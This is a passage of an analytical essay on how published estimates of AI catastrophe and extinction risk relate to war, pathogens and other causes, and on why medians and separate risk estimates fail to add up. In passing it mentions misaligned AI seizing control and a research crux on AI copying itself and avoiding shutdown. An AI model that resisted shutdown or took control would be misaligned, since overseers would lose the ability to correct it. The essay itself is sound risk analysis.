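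Participants also described interactions that would lower the risk. Governments, protesters and criminals might attack AI systems and delay AGI, or a war might destroy the buildings that housed it. One team pointed out that a misaligned AI would have to contend with the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers. Another thought AI could make a nuclear first strike either more or less feasible. The published medians don't show how much weight anyone gave to these possibilities. Some participants contributed more to the summaries than others, so an argument could have influenced many forecasts without being written down.

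### The named causes and the separate total

The institute asked about several causes of catastrophe and extinction, and separately about the total risk. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
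| **Sum of the causes** | **7.98%** | **0.47%** |
| **Total, from a separate question** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

The separate total is higher in both columns, and for extinction it is more than twice the sum. It is tempting to read the difference as the risk that these dangers combine, but even if every number came from one perfectly consistent person, that reading would be wrong. For such a person:

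total = sum of the causes − overlap + risk outside the named causes

For catastrophe, the risk outside the named causes would have to exceed the overlap between them by 1.07 percentage points. For example, there might be no overlap and 1.07 points of outside risk, or AI-started nuclear wars might account for 2 points of overlap, with 3.07 points of outside risk. The published numbers fit both cases equally well. Counting AI-started wars twice raises the sum of the named causes, so it can't explain why the total is higher than that sum.

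The outside risk could come from a conventional war, a technology nobody has thought of, or certain combinations of the named causes. If a nuclear war killed 6% of humanity and an unrelated pandemic killed another 6% within the same five years, together they would count towards the total, but neither would reach the 10% threshold on its own. Combinations like this one widen the gap between the sum and the total, while others narrow it.

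The numbers in the table are also medians across forecasters, and medians don't add up as one person's probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters consider only AI and nuclear war, and think the two could never both happen. The first gives AI 3% and nuclear war 0.1%. The second gives AI 0.1% and nuclear war 3%. The third gives each 0.1%. The median for each cause is 0.1%, so the medians add up to 0.2%. But the three forecasters' totals are 3.1%, 3.1% and 0.2%, with a median of 3.1%. The median total is much higher than the sum of the medians, even though nobody considered an interaction or an unnamed cause. With other numbers, it could be lower.

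The pathogen figures came from a one-off survey that most participants answered after the main tournament. The institute had left engineered and natural pathogens out of the tournament because its funders worried that discussing biological threats could spread dangerous information. The survey answers did not go through the tournament's four stages, and the pathogen row in the table is the sum of two medians.

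The superforecasters' extinction figures for 2050 are another reason not to read much into the gap. Their figures for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes add up to about 0.04%, while their separate estimate of the total is 0.3%. The institute has no pathogen figure for 2050, but adding the whole of the 2100 figure would raise the sum only to about 0.05%. If the gap were real, unnamed causes would be more than four times as dangerous as all the named ones combined. Some superforecasters may have believed this, but it seems likelier that the gap arose because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, or because people gave rough answers to questions about very small probabilities.

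The experts' forecasts don't allow a comparable calculation, because the "domain experts" were different people for each subject. The 3% for AI extinction came from 29 AI experts, while 13 nuclear experts gave 0.55% for nuclear extinction.

Subtracting each participant's sum from that participant's total would remove the problem with medians, but it would still show only the difference between the outside risk and the overlap. To separate them, the institute would have to ask for the probability that AI and nuclear weapons both cause the same catastrophe.

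### If artificial general intelligence arrives

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world just as profoundly.

| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
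| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row covers only people who answered the later survey, which is why its figures are lower than the tournament's 0.38% and 3%.

A common cause would produce this pattern. If AGI made a takeover, an engineered pandemic and a great war all more likely, those dangers would be concentrated in futures with AGI. An unconditional estimate averages over futures with and without it. If AI could cause extinction by 2100 only where AGI had arrived by 2070, the implied chance of AGI by 2070 would be 22.5% for the superforecasters (their unconditional 0.225% divided by their conditional 1%) and about 33% for the experts.

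But the same increase would appear if AGI made only misalignment more dangerous. The survey is good evidence that participants saw AGI as a cause of extinction risk, but much weaker evidence that they saw it as a cause of several risks at once. Answers to the same question about nuclear war and pathogens would help show which they believed.

The wording also changed between the tournament, which asked about extinction caused by AI, and the later survey, which asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause. Superforecasters in the main tournament had already put extinction from any cause at 1%, the same as their later answer assuming AGI. Respondents may well have understood the later question to be about AI, since it began by assuming AGI. But if they took it literally, the new wording could explain some or all of the fourfold increase.

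The experts' answers also depended on how the survey described advanced AI. The institute asked a parallel question about transformative AI, defined by a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. On that question, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%, half their figure for AGI. The superforecasters' median was still 1%.

### What the forecasters got wrong about AI progress

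By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts and shows that both groups underestimated AI progress.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Language models' actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
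| Language models' actual score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not outperform a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed current trends would continue.

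The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The experts predicted AI progress more accurately, but that does not show that 3% is a better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI than 0.38%.

Underestimating AI progress may have lowered forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, because those who thought AGI was unlikely by 2070 gave little weight to the futures in which they considered extinction most likely. The superforecasters who answered the later survey would raise their estimate from 0.225% to 1% if they were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' estimate was 2% without that assumption, so mistaken expectations about the speed of AI progress account for less than half of the gap between the two groups. The rest comes from disagreement about what AGI would do. Forecasters who were surprised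 by AI progress might have to revise their views on that as well.

### An argument between sceptics and worried experts

The institute's next project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find the source of their disagreement. It brought together 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. They read, wrote and argued for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

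Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to arguments made during the project.

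The two groups barely disagreed about whether very capable AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If an existential catastrophe from AI required such a system, the medians would imply that the risk once it existed was about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after such AI arrived, and how soon. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

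The groups were much closer on a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were:

- AI causes human extinction, intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse.
- Misalignment halves the human population.
- People's average rating of their own well-being falls below 4 out of 10 because of misaligned AI, accidents or misuse.

The median probability that at least one of these would happen was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The two groups were much closer on this question, which covered a longer period and more outcomes, than on existential catastrophe by 2100, where the concerned group's median was more than 160 times the sceptics'.

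Rosenberg and colleagues worded these outcomes to be mutually exclusive, so that each participant's probabilities could be added without double-counting. This wording does not measure how the causes interact. A participant who imagines a terrorist's AI system escaping control and killing everyone has to classify the extinction as either intended by the AI or a result of misuse. None of the descriptions mentions war. If AI helped start a war that halved the population, it is unclear whether that would count, because the population outcome requires misalignment.

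Participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would change their estimates if they happened, usually by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The concerned group's other leading cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power in harmful ways. The prospect of new weapons therefore mattered to the sceptics' estimates of AI risk.

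### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues developed cruxes into a method for choosing forecasting questions. In a conditional tree, forecasters start with an outcome, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and estimate how much an earlier event would change its probability. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions based on the interviewees' ideas. The extinction question used the tournament's definition, so it covered a nuclear war started by AI if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

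One of the examples in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* shows how the estimates fit together. A sceptic gives AI catastrophe a 1% probability and some earlier event a 20% probability. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it does not, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 1%:

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% = 1.0%

McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative an event C would be about the outcome U by its value of information:

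VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Dividing VOI by its largest possible value gives the share of a person's uncertainty about U that they expect the answer to remove. In the example, that share is about 9.5%.

Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of AI extinction below 1%, rated a selection of the questions. These five had the highest average shares:

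| Event | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, free movement, the internet or similar necessities | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI system that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 1.37% |

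The best of the ten popular questions that McCaslin and colleagues took from existing forecasting platforms scored only 0.28%.

The top event combines an AI disaster with a failure to respond to it. Experts often proposed such combinations. Of 25 questions about alignment, ten joined different themes, and eight of those ten required every condition to hold. McCaslin and colleagues point out that estimates for each condition alone can't show whether the combined effect would be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

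All these conditional estimates are about extinction caused by AI. They show how much a person would revise that single total after learning, for example, that extinction-level pathogens were feasible, but not how much a misaligned AI system would raise the probability of war. The score also doesn't show whether an event raises or lowers the risk, because either kind of event can be equally informative.

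An event can score well without causing extinction. High revenue from deep learning, for example, would be a sign that very capable AI was arriving. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit the trees to causal links or ask the experts which links they thought were causal. A high score may therefore reflect a common cause of the event and extinction, in which case preventing the event might not reduce the risk.

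They also ran a survey on four events from the table, leaving out revenue. Each event could happen or not, which gives 16 combinations. The eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction caused by AI given that combination.

Answers in this form can show an interaction directly. Suppose someone puts the extinction risk at 0.1% if neither of two events happens, 0.5% if only the first does and 0.4% if only the second does. If the effects added up, the risk with both would be 0.8%. An answer of 2% would mean that the interaction adds 1.2 percentage points when both events happen. If the person gives that a 5% chance, the interaction adds 0.06 percentage points to their total risk. The probabilities of the 16 combinations also show whether the person expects the events to occur together.

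This design is better suited to finding interactions than asking about each cause alone, but none of the four events was a war between major powers, so even complete and consistent answers would provide little evidence about how conflict affects misalignment or misuse. The task was also difficult. In the main survey, McCaslin and colleagues used software to catch answers that broke the rules of probability, then asked respondents to correct them.

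### Metaculus and the principal cause

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can submit forecasts. lbiii (2024) asked forecasters there whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. The platform's forecast was 2% in October 2025.

An older set of Metaculus questions, the Ragnarök series, asks separately about the chance of a global catastrophe and its cause. One question assumes that a catastrophe has occurred and asks whether "an artificial intelligence failure-mode" was responsible. In October 2025, the forecast from 433 forecasters was 27%. Like the percentages in the 2020 survey of AI scenarios, this is a share of the total risk.

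A companion question on Metaculus describes an AI catastrophe as one that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years and is "principally" due to the deployment of AI systems. Under the tournament's "but for" rule, a nuclear war that began with an AI outage would count under both AI and nuclear weapons. On Metaculus, a forecaster would have to decide whether the war was mainly due to the outage or to the weapons, because a catastrophe normally has only one principal cause. If each catastrophe has one principal cause, the shares for all possible causes add up to 100%, but the AI share may leave out disasters that would not have happened without AI.

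It is also unclear whether misuse counts. If an AI system helps terrorists exactly as they ask, it has not failed in the ordinary sense, so "failure-mode" seems to exclude this case, although "deployment of AI systems" seems to cover it. Two forecasters with the same beliefs about terrorism could therefore reasonably give different answers.

A question that doesn't specify a cause avoids these problems. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 2% from 142 forecasters in October 2025. It covers extinction by any route or combination of routes, but only for five years after AGI arrives. Like any question about extinction, it gives forecasters little incentive to predict extinction, because they couldn't be rewarded if it happened.

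### Questions that cross causes

Some Metaculus questions are about what would follow a disaster. One is whether the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. The forecast was 80%, though only 34 people contributed. The question resembles the top-ranked event in the conditional-trees study, and the forecast suggests that a large AI disaster would not reliably lead governments to prevent the next one.

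Another question is whether humanity would go extinct within 20 years of its population falling below 400 million, if that fall happens by 2100. Its 44 forecasters put the chance at 22%. This is relevant to Q, which in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula is the chance of avoiding an existential outcome after a catastrophe. The question covers a fall from any cause, including a war that AI made worse. But the 22% is an average over all possible causes, so it does not show whether people would be less likely to survive a war if misaligned AI systems were also spreading.

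The tournament covered AI and pathogens in separate questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute has since gathered forecasts from experts and skilled forecasters on biological risks that language models make worse. The institute's 2026 survey compared each expert's estimate of AI risk with the same expert's estimate of total risk, which avoided the tournament's problem of adding medians.

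## Personal estimates by individual researchers

When one person estimates a whole list of risks, every figure reflects the same beliefs, so adding the figures doesn't mix one forecaster's view of AI with another's view of nuclear war. The fullest such list is in *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, though its figures are now mostly of historical interest.

### Ord's table

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an irreversible collapse or an inescapable dystopia. His estimates cover the century to 2120. The odds below come from the database of existential-risk estimates in Aird (2020), and the sum and the total assuming independence are calculated from them.

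| Cause | Odds | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
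| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Sum of the rows** | **1 in 5.3** | **19.0%** |
| **Total if the causes are independent** | **1 in 5.6** | **17.8%** |
| **Ord's stated total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

Humanity can lose its long-term potential only once, so if each row gives the chance that its cause will be the one to destroy that potential, the rows should add up to the total. They add up to 19.0%, which is closer to 1 in 5 than to 1 in 6. If the rows are instead stand-alone probabilities and the causes are independent, the total is 17.8%, which rounds to 1 in 6.

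This is only weak evidence that the rows are stand-alone probabilities, because the difference is smaller than the possible rounding error. Lowering the AI row from 10% to 7.7% would bring the plain sum down to 1 in 6, and Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird finds even this margin surprisingly narrow for such uncertain events.

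Even an unrounded total would provide little evidence about correlation. Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that the 10% for AI combines a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that they lose control of the future if they do. If engineered pandemics could destroy humanity's potential only in the half of futures that contain such an AI, the two risks would share a strong common cause. Yet the combined risk would be 12.7%, compared with 13.0% if they were independent.

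Combining risks can also have surprising effects on priorities. Two independent risks of 10% and 90% give a total risk of 91%. Removing the smaller one lowers the total by 1 percentage point, while removing the larger one lowers it by 81 points, even though it is only nine times as large. Ord notes in an appendix that such effects are slight when all the risks are close to zero. With the figures in the table, and assuming independence, removing the risk from AI would lower the total by 9.1 points instead of 10, and removing engineered pandemics would lower it by 2.8 instead of 3.3.

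The estimates allow for people's response to danger. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the total would be about 1 in 3 if the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks. He halves that figure because he expects people to act after near misses and clear signs of the technologies' power. Small disasters therefore reduce the risk of large ones in these estimates, but the table doesn't show whether a warning about one route to catastrophe would reduce the risk from another. For example, a terrorist attack using AI might make governments more careful about both terrorism and misaligned AI, or only about terrorism.

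### What the AI row includes

Ord does not define "unaligned AI" precisely. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird lists five kinds of catastrophe that the 10% might cover:

- AI systems do not try to do what their operators want.
- They try, but make catastrophic mistakes.
- They succeed, but serve a malicious or power-hungry operator.
- They follow the values that humanity believes it has, which turn out to be the wrong ones.
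- They do their intended job but make the world less stable, for example by upsetting nuclear strategy.

The third is misuse, and the fifth falls under conflict. Ord mainly discusses the first. He thinks the most plausible existential risk from AI is a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power. Aird could not tell whether the 10% covers all of these or only some, and if only some, whether the rest were left out or were too small to matter.

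Other rows probably include some AI catastrophes. A pandemic caused by terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen would most naturally fall under engineered pandemics. A nuclear war that began with an AI failure could fall under nuclear war. A dictator's use of obedient AI to take permanent control might fall under "other risks from human activity", which includes dystopias. The 10% is therefore unsafe to quote as the total probability of AI catastrophe, which can't be calculated from the table.

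### War between great powers as a risk factor

Dividing catastrophes by cause hides how much one danger contributes to another. Ord addresses this with risk factors, conditions that increase existential risk whether or not they could destroy humanity's potential directly. He took the idea from research on the global burden of disease, in which researchers divide ill health among diseases but also estimate how much would disappear if nobody smoked.

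His main example is war between great powers. He thinks removing it would eliminate about a tenth of all existential risk over the century, or 1.7 percentage points. He puts the risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%, so at least 1.6 of those points must come from other rows in the table. Most must come from AI, engineered pandemics, and the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, which make up nearly all of the remaining risk. Ord thinks the risk would fall because states with no such war to fear would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

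The 1.7 points are already part of the 1 in 6, so adding them to the total would count them twice. Their inclusion is better evidence of what kind of probability the rows contain than the table's arithmetic is. The AI row seems to be an all-inclusive estimate, because it describes a world in which great powers might go to war.

It is less clear how much of the tenth is a causal effect. In the book, Ord asks how much of the risk would disappear "if you knew" that the great powers would not fight each other. In the interview, he imagined pressing a button that rules such a war out. The answers can differ because pressing the button might prevent the war without stopping a race to build AI, whereas learning that there will be no war is evidence that rival states got on well, and perhaps that they never raced.

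Ord also points out that the contributions of risk factors need not add up to the total risk, because they overlap. For example, if a catastrophe requires both a war and a misaligned AI system, removing either would prevent it, so its whole probability counts towards the contribution of each.

He made a rougher guess about climate change, which the table lists at 0.1%. He thought that if climate change stopped being a problem, existential risk would fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, largely because climate change strains governments and international relations. He also suggested that this strain might increase the biggest risks by about a tenth. For AI and engineered pandemics together, that increase would be 1.2 percentage points, slightly above the top of his range and about 12 times the figure listed for climate change.

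The essay *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that *The Precipice* measures the contributions of "quasi-independent hazards". This is a fair description of the book's table, but less so of the book as a whole, which connects the hazards through risk factors. However, Ord estimates the effect of war on all the risks combined, which doesn't show how much of the AI risk depends on war. If war contributed a tenth of every row, the AI risk without war would be 9%. If the whole effect outside the nuclear row fell on AI, that figure would be about 8.4%. If the effect fell mostly on engineered pandemics, the AI row would hardly change.

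### Two disasters at once

Ord was more sceptical about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters do together what neither could do alone. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. He accepted that a disaster might be more likely than 1 in 100, but said only a fraction of such disasters would be severe enough to interact with another. He found it hard to reach a large probability unless the two were strongly correlated. He said that few people had tried, and that he would welcome a frightening example.

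He gives a full-scale nuclear war this century a 5% chance of happening and a 2% chance of ending humanity's potential if it does, which produces the 0.1% in the table. That leaves a 4.9% chance that the war happens and humanity survives with its potential intact. If such a war doubled the later risk from unaligned AI from 10% to 20%, because the surviving governments were too weak or too suspicious of one another to control it, the total risk would rise by 0.49 percentage points, nearly five times the 0.1% for nuclear war. If the war instead halved the AI risk by destroying chip factories, the total would fall by about 0.25 points.

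Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, but both are bigger than Ord's argument suggests. He multiplied two small probabilities, but a survivable war is fairly likely by comparison and would change the largest risk in the table. Koehler similarly said in the interview that a risk factor matters most when it acts on a big risk.

Wiblin suspected that stories in which several things go wrong appeal to people because the extra details make them vivid, even though each detail makes the story less likely. Ord thought this might be true, but warned that it is too easy to invent a bias to explain away an argument. His warning seems right here, because the case for the nuclear example depends on its numbers, not on how vivid it is.

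*A critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematical treatment of combined risks but raises a more basic doubt about his estimates, which rest on his judgement and that of the experts he consulted. It found no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and its four authors disagreed about whether estimates like these are better than none.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new probabilities, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had moved far. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed. Some of his reasons connect different routes to catastrophe. Language models could help more people learn to make dangerous pathogens, and a race among the largest technology companies could push AI laboratories into riskier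 releases. He also thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. If war between great powers is a risk factor, the greater chance of war should have raised the risk from AI too.

### Christiano's exclusive outcomes

In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a set of estimates to clear up confusion about his views. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and he thought the question had many versions with different answers.

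He separated death from a bad future. An AI takeover, as he uses the term, leaves the world governed by AI systems that neither share people's values nor care much about helping them. It need not kill anyone. He put its probability at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those AI systems later build. The rest of his estimates fit around that figure:

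| Outcome | Probability | Part in which most humans die |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die for another reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | 9% |
| Neither of these, but humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% | None |
| **Total** | **46%** | **20%** |

The estimates for deaths and the 46% total cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano set no time limit for his takeover estimate, though he expected almost all of that risk to fall within the same period.

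The parts add up because each outcome excludes the ones above it. If a war leaves people unable to stop an AI takeover, the result counts only as takeover. If an AI failure starts a war that kills most people and no AI system takes over, it counts only in the 9%. The total therefore includes combined cases and counts each one once. However, the second row covers both misuse and conflict, and the third must also include some misuse because it covers permanent dystopias. Christiano also acknowledged that he had mistakenly treated the 9% as a risk of extinction when adding it to the total, although he had defined it as the death of more than half of humanity.

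As with the scenarios in the 2020 survey, these exclusive categories do not show how much preventing one outcome would lower the total. According to Christiano's figures, things go wrong in 24 of every 78 futures without a takeover, or about 31%. If researchers eliminated the risk of takeover, and the futures they saved went wrong at that same rate, the total would fall from 46% to 31%, a drop of 15 points rather than 22. The drop would be smaller if the conditions that lead to takeover, such as a reckless race, also lead to war.

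Like Ord, Christiano factored in people's efforts to avoid disaster. Without any such effort, he would raise the chance of takeover by systems that humans build from 15% to 50%. If the neglect continued indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover might be 80% to 90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. That condition makes this one of the few published figures for misalignment alone. However, Christiano doubted that a world with no effort to prevent takeover was a fully coherent scenario.

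He asked readers not to take any of the numbers too seriously. He said that only the 15% was closely related to his work, and that he might give 50% for something one day and 33% or 66% on another. He suggested treating the numbers as having half a significant figure.

One reply used a simpler breakdown. Its writer thought that AI systems had a 40% chance of becoming able to take over the world before people solved alignment, assuming that one or the other happened. Misuse had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The writer also reserved 33% for futures that fit none of these categories, and arrived at 24% for takeover and 31% for all the catastrophes described. The arithmetic can be reconstructed from the 67% of futures that do fit:

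- Misuse causes a catastrophe in a tenth of them, or 6.7% of all futures.
- Takeover happens in 40% of what remains, or 24.1%.
- The two together make 30.8%.

This matches the independence formula, so the interaction term is zero. The writer may have believed that misuse and misalignment do not affect each other, or may have multiplied the numbers without considering whether they do. The 33% could include hybrids the writer had not thought of.

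### Totals without parts

Most well-known estimates come with no breakdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes two of them. In 2023, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation as a whole at 10% to 25%.

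Neither phrase specifies a death toll or a deadline. Christiano's answers show how much this could matter. On the same day, he gave 20% for most people dying, 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for an irreversibly damaged future. One reader, whose own figure for a damaged future was 80% to 90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. Much of the disagreement this reader had expected came from comparing different events.

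In the 2023 interview where he gave his range, Amodei described it as combining the risk that the model itself goes wrong, the risk that people, organisations or nations misuse it, and the risk that it causes conflict among them. It is impossible to tell whether he added three numbers, allowed for overlap, or chose a single range for all three by intuition.

People who quote such totals can easily treat them as estimates of a narrower risk. Scher and colleagues present both figures as evidence of broad agreement that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Amodei's range doesn't reveal how likely he thought misalignment was, because he could have given the same range while attributing most of the danger to misuse. Scher and colleagues compare the routes more clearly when giving their own view, though without numbers. They think that wars, attacks and oppression involving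 AI could be unprecedented catastrophes, but that humanity would probably survive them, and they regard permanent disempowerment by AI systems as the greater danger.

Other leaders of AI companies have given warnings without probabilities. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Elon Musk of xAI calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation.

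### Different events in one list

Aird's database brings many personal estimates together. It dates from 2020, and under the heading of AI it puts Ord's 10% beside estimates from researchers including James Fodor, Rohin Shah, Stuart Armstrong, Buck Shlegeris and Christiano. They measure quite different things:

| Estimate by | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | Existential risk from unaligned AI over 100 years, through one pathway |
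| Shah, 2020 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans |
| Ord, 2020 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 |
| Christiano, 2019 | About 10% | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI |
| Armstrong, 2014 | 33% to 50% | Humanity not surviving AI |
| Shlegeris, 2020 | 50% | "AI-induced existential risk" |

Christiano's 10% is an expected loss of value, not a probability of catastrophe. It could represent a 10% chance of losing everything of value or a 20% chance of losing half of it. The 22% he gave in 2023 is a probability of takeover, so the two figures are not evidence that his estimate doubled in four years.

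Fodor's estimate, made in direct reply to Ord's, is 200 times smaller. Aird notes that it excludes misuse and competition between powerful AI systems. If Ord's 10% includes them, the difference in scope explains part of the gap, but probably not much of it. Ord thought the most plausible danger was an AI system seizing control, so the two mainly disagree about misalignment.

The database also contains overlapping categories. In a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 4% from "wars (including civil wars)" and 1% from nuclear wars. Adding up the survey's estimates would probably count nuclear war twice.

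Aird warns that the estimates in each category mostly don't refer to exactly the same thing, and that many estimators had seen one another's figures. The database nevertheless converts eight estimates of total risk into a common rate per century and averages them. These include Ord's estimate, the astronomer Martin Rees's view that present civilisation has at most an even chance of surviving the century, and a Metaculus forecast of the probability that no humans will be alive in 2100. The average is 18.2%, close to Ord's 1 in 6, but it isn't the probability of any particular event.

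## Experiments on how people judge a whole and its parts

An overall probability of AI catastrophe covers every combination of misalignment, misuse and conflict, but people can't account for combinations they don't think of. Psychologists have tested how estimates change when a question lists possibilities that a broader question leaves unstated.

### Support theory and the unpacking effect

In probability theory, an event's probability doesn't depend on how someone describes it. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning or any other accident" are the same event. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions, not to events. On their account, a person compares the evidence that comes to mind for a description H with the evidence for its alternative A. If s is the strength of that evidence, or "support",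 the judged probability is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

A description that lists particular cases usually has more support than one that doesn't, so people judge it more probable, which is called the unpacking effect. Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 5 and "AI does not cause a catastrophe" has a support of 95, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 5%. If naming misalignment, misuse and conflict raises the first figure to 8, the judged probability rises to 8/(8 + 95), or 7.8%, although the event is the same.

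Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the effect on doctors. Fifty-nine junior doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given the same list with appendicitis and two other diagnoses added. All knew that the patient had only one condition, so "none of the above" on the short list covered the same possibilities as the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list. The doctors gave those possibilities an average total probability of 50% on the short list and 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was given 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

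The 2020 survey of AI scenarios had a similar leftover category, "other scenarios", with a mean of 25%. If its designers had also listed some hybrids by name, respondents might well have given those hybrids and "other scenarios" a total of more than 25%, and the original five scenarios less.

In another of the experiments, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

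| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Sum** | **164%** |

Only one of these can happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%. The physicians even knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. When Redelmeier and colleagues divided the possibilities into two, survival and death in hospital, separate groups of medical students gave averages of 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. This suggests that people give too little weight to alternatives that the question leaves them to fill in, rather than simply exaggerating whatever it asks about.

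A sum of 164% is obviously wrong for mutually exclusive outcomes, but the same error would be hard to spot in estimates of AI risk. If one group's separate estimates for three routes add up to 12%, and a similar group puts the overall risk at 9%, the extra 3 percentage points could come from overlap, unpacking or both.

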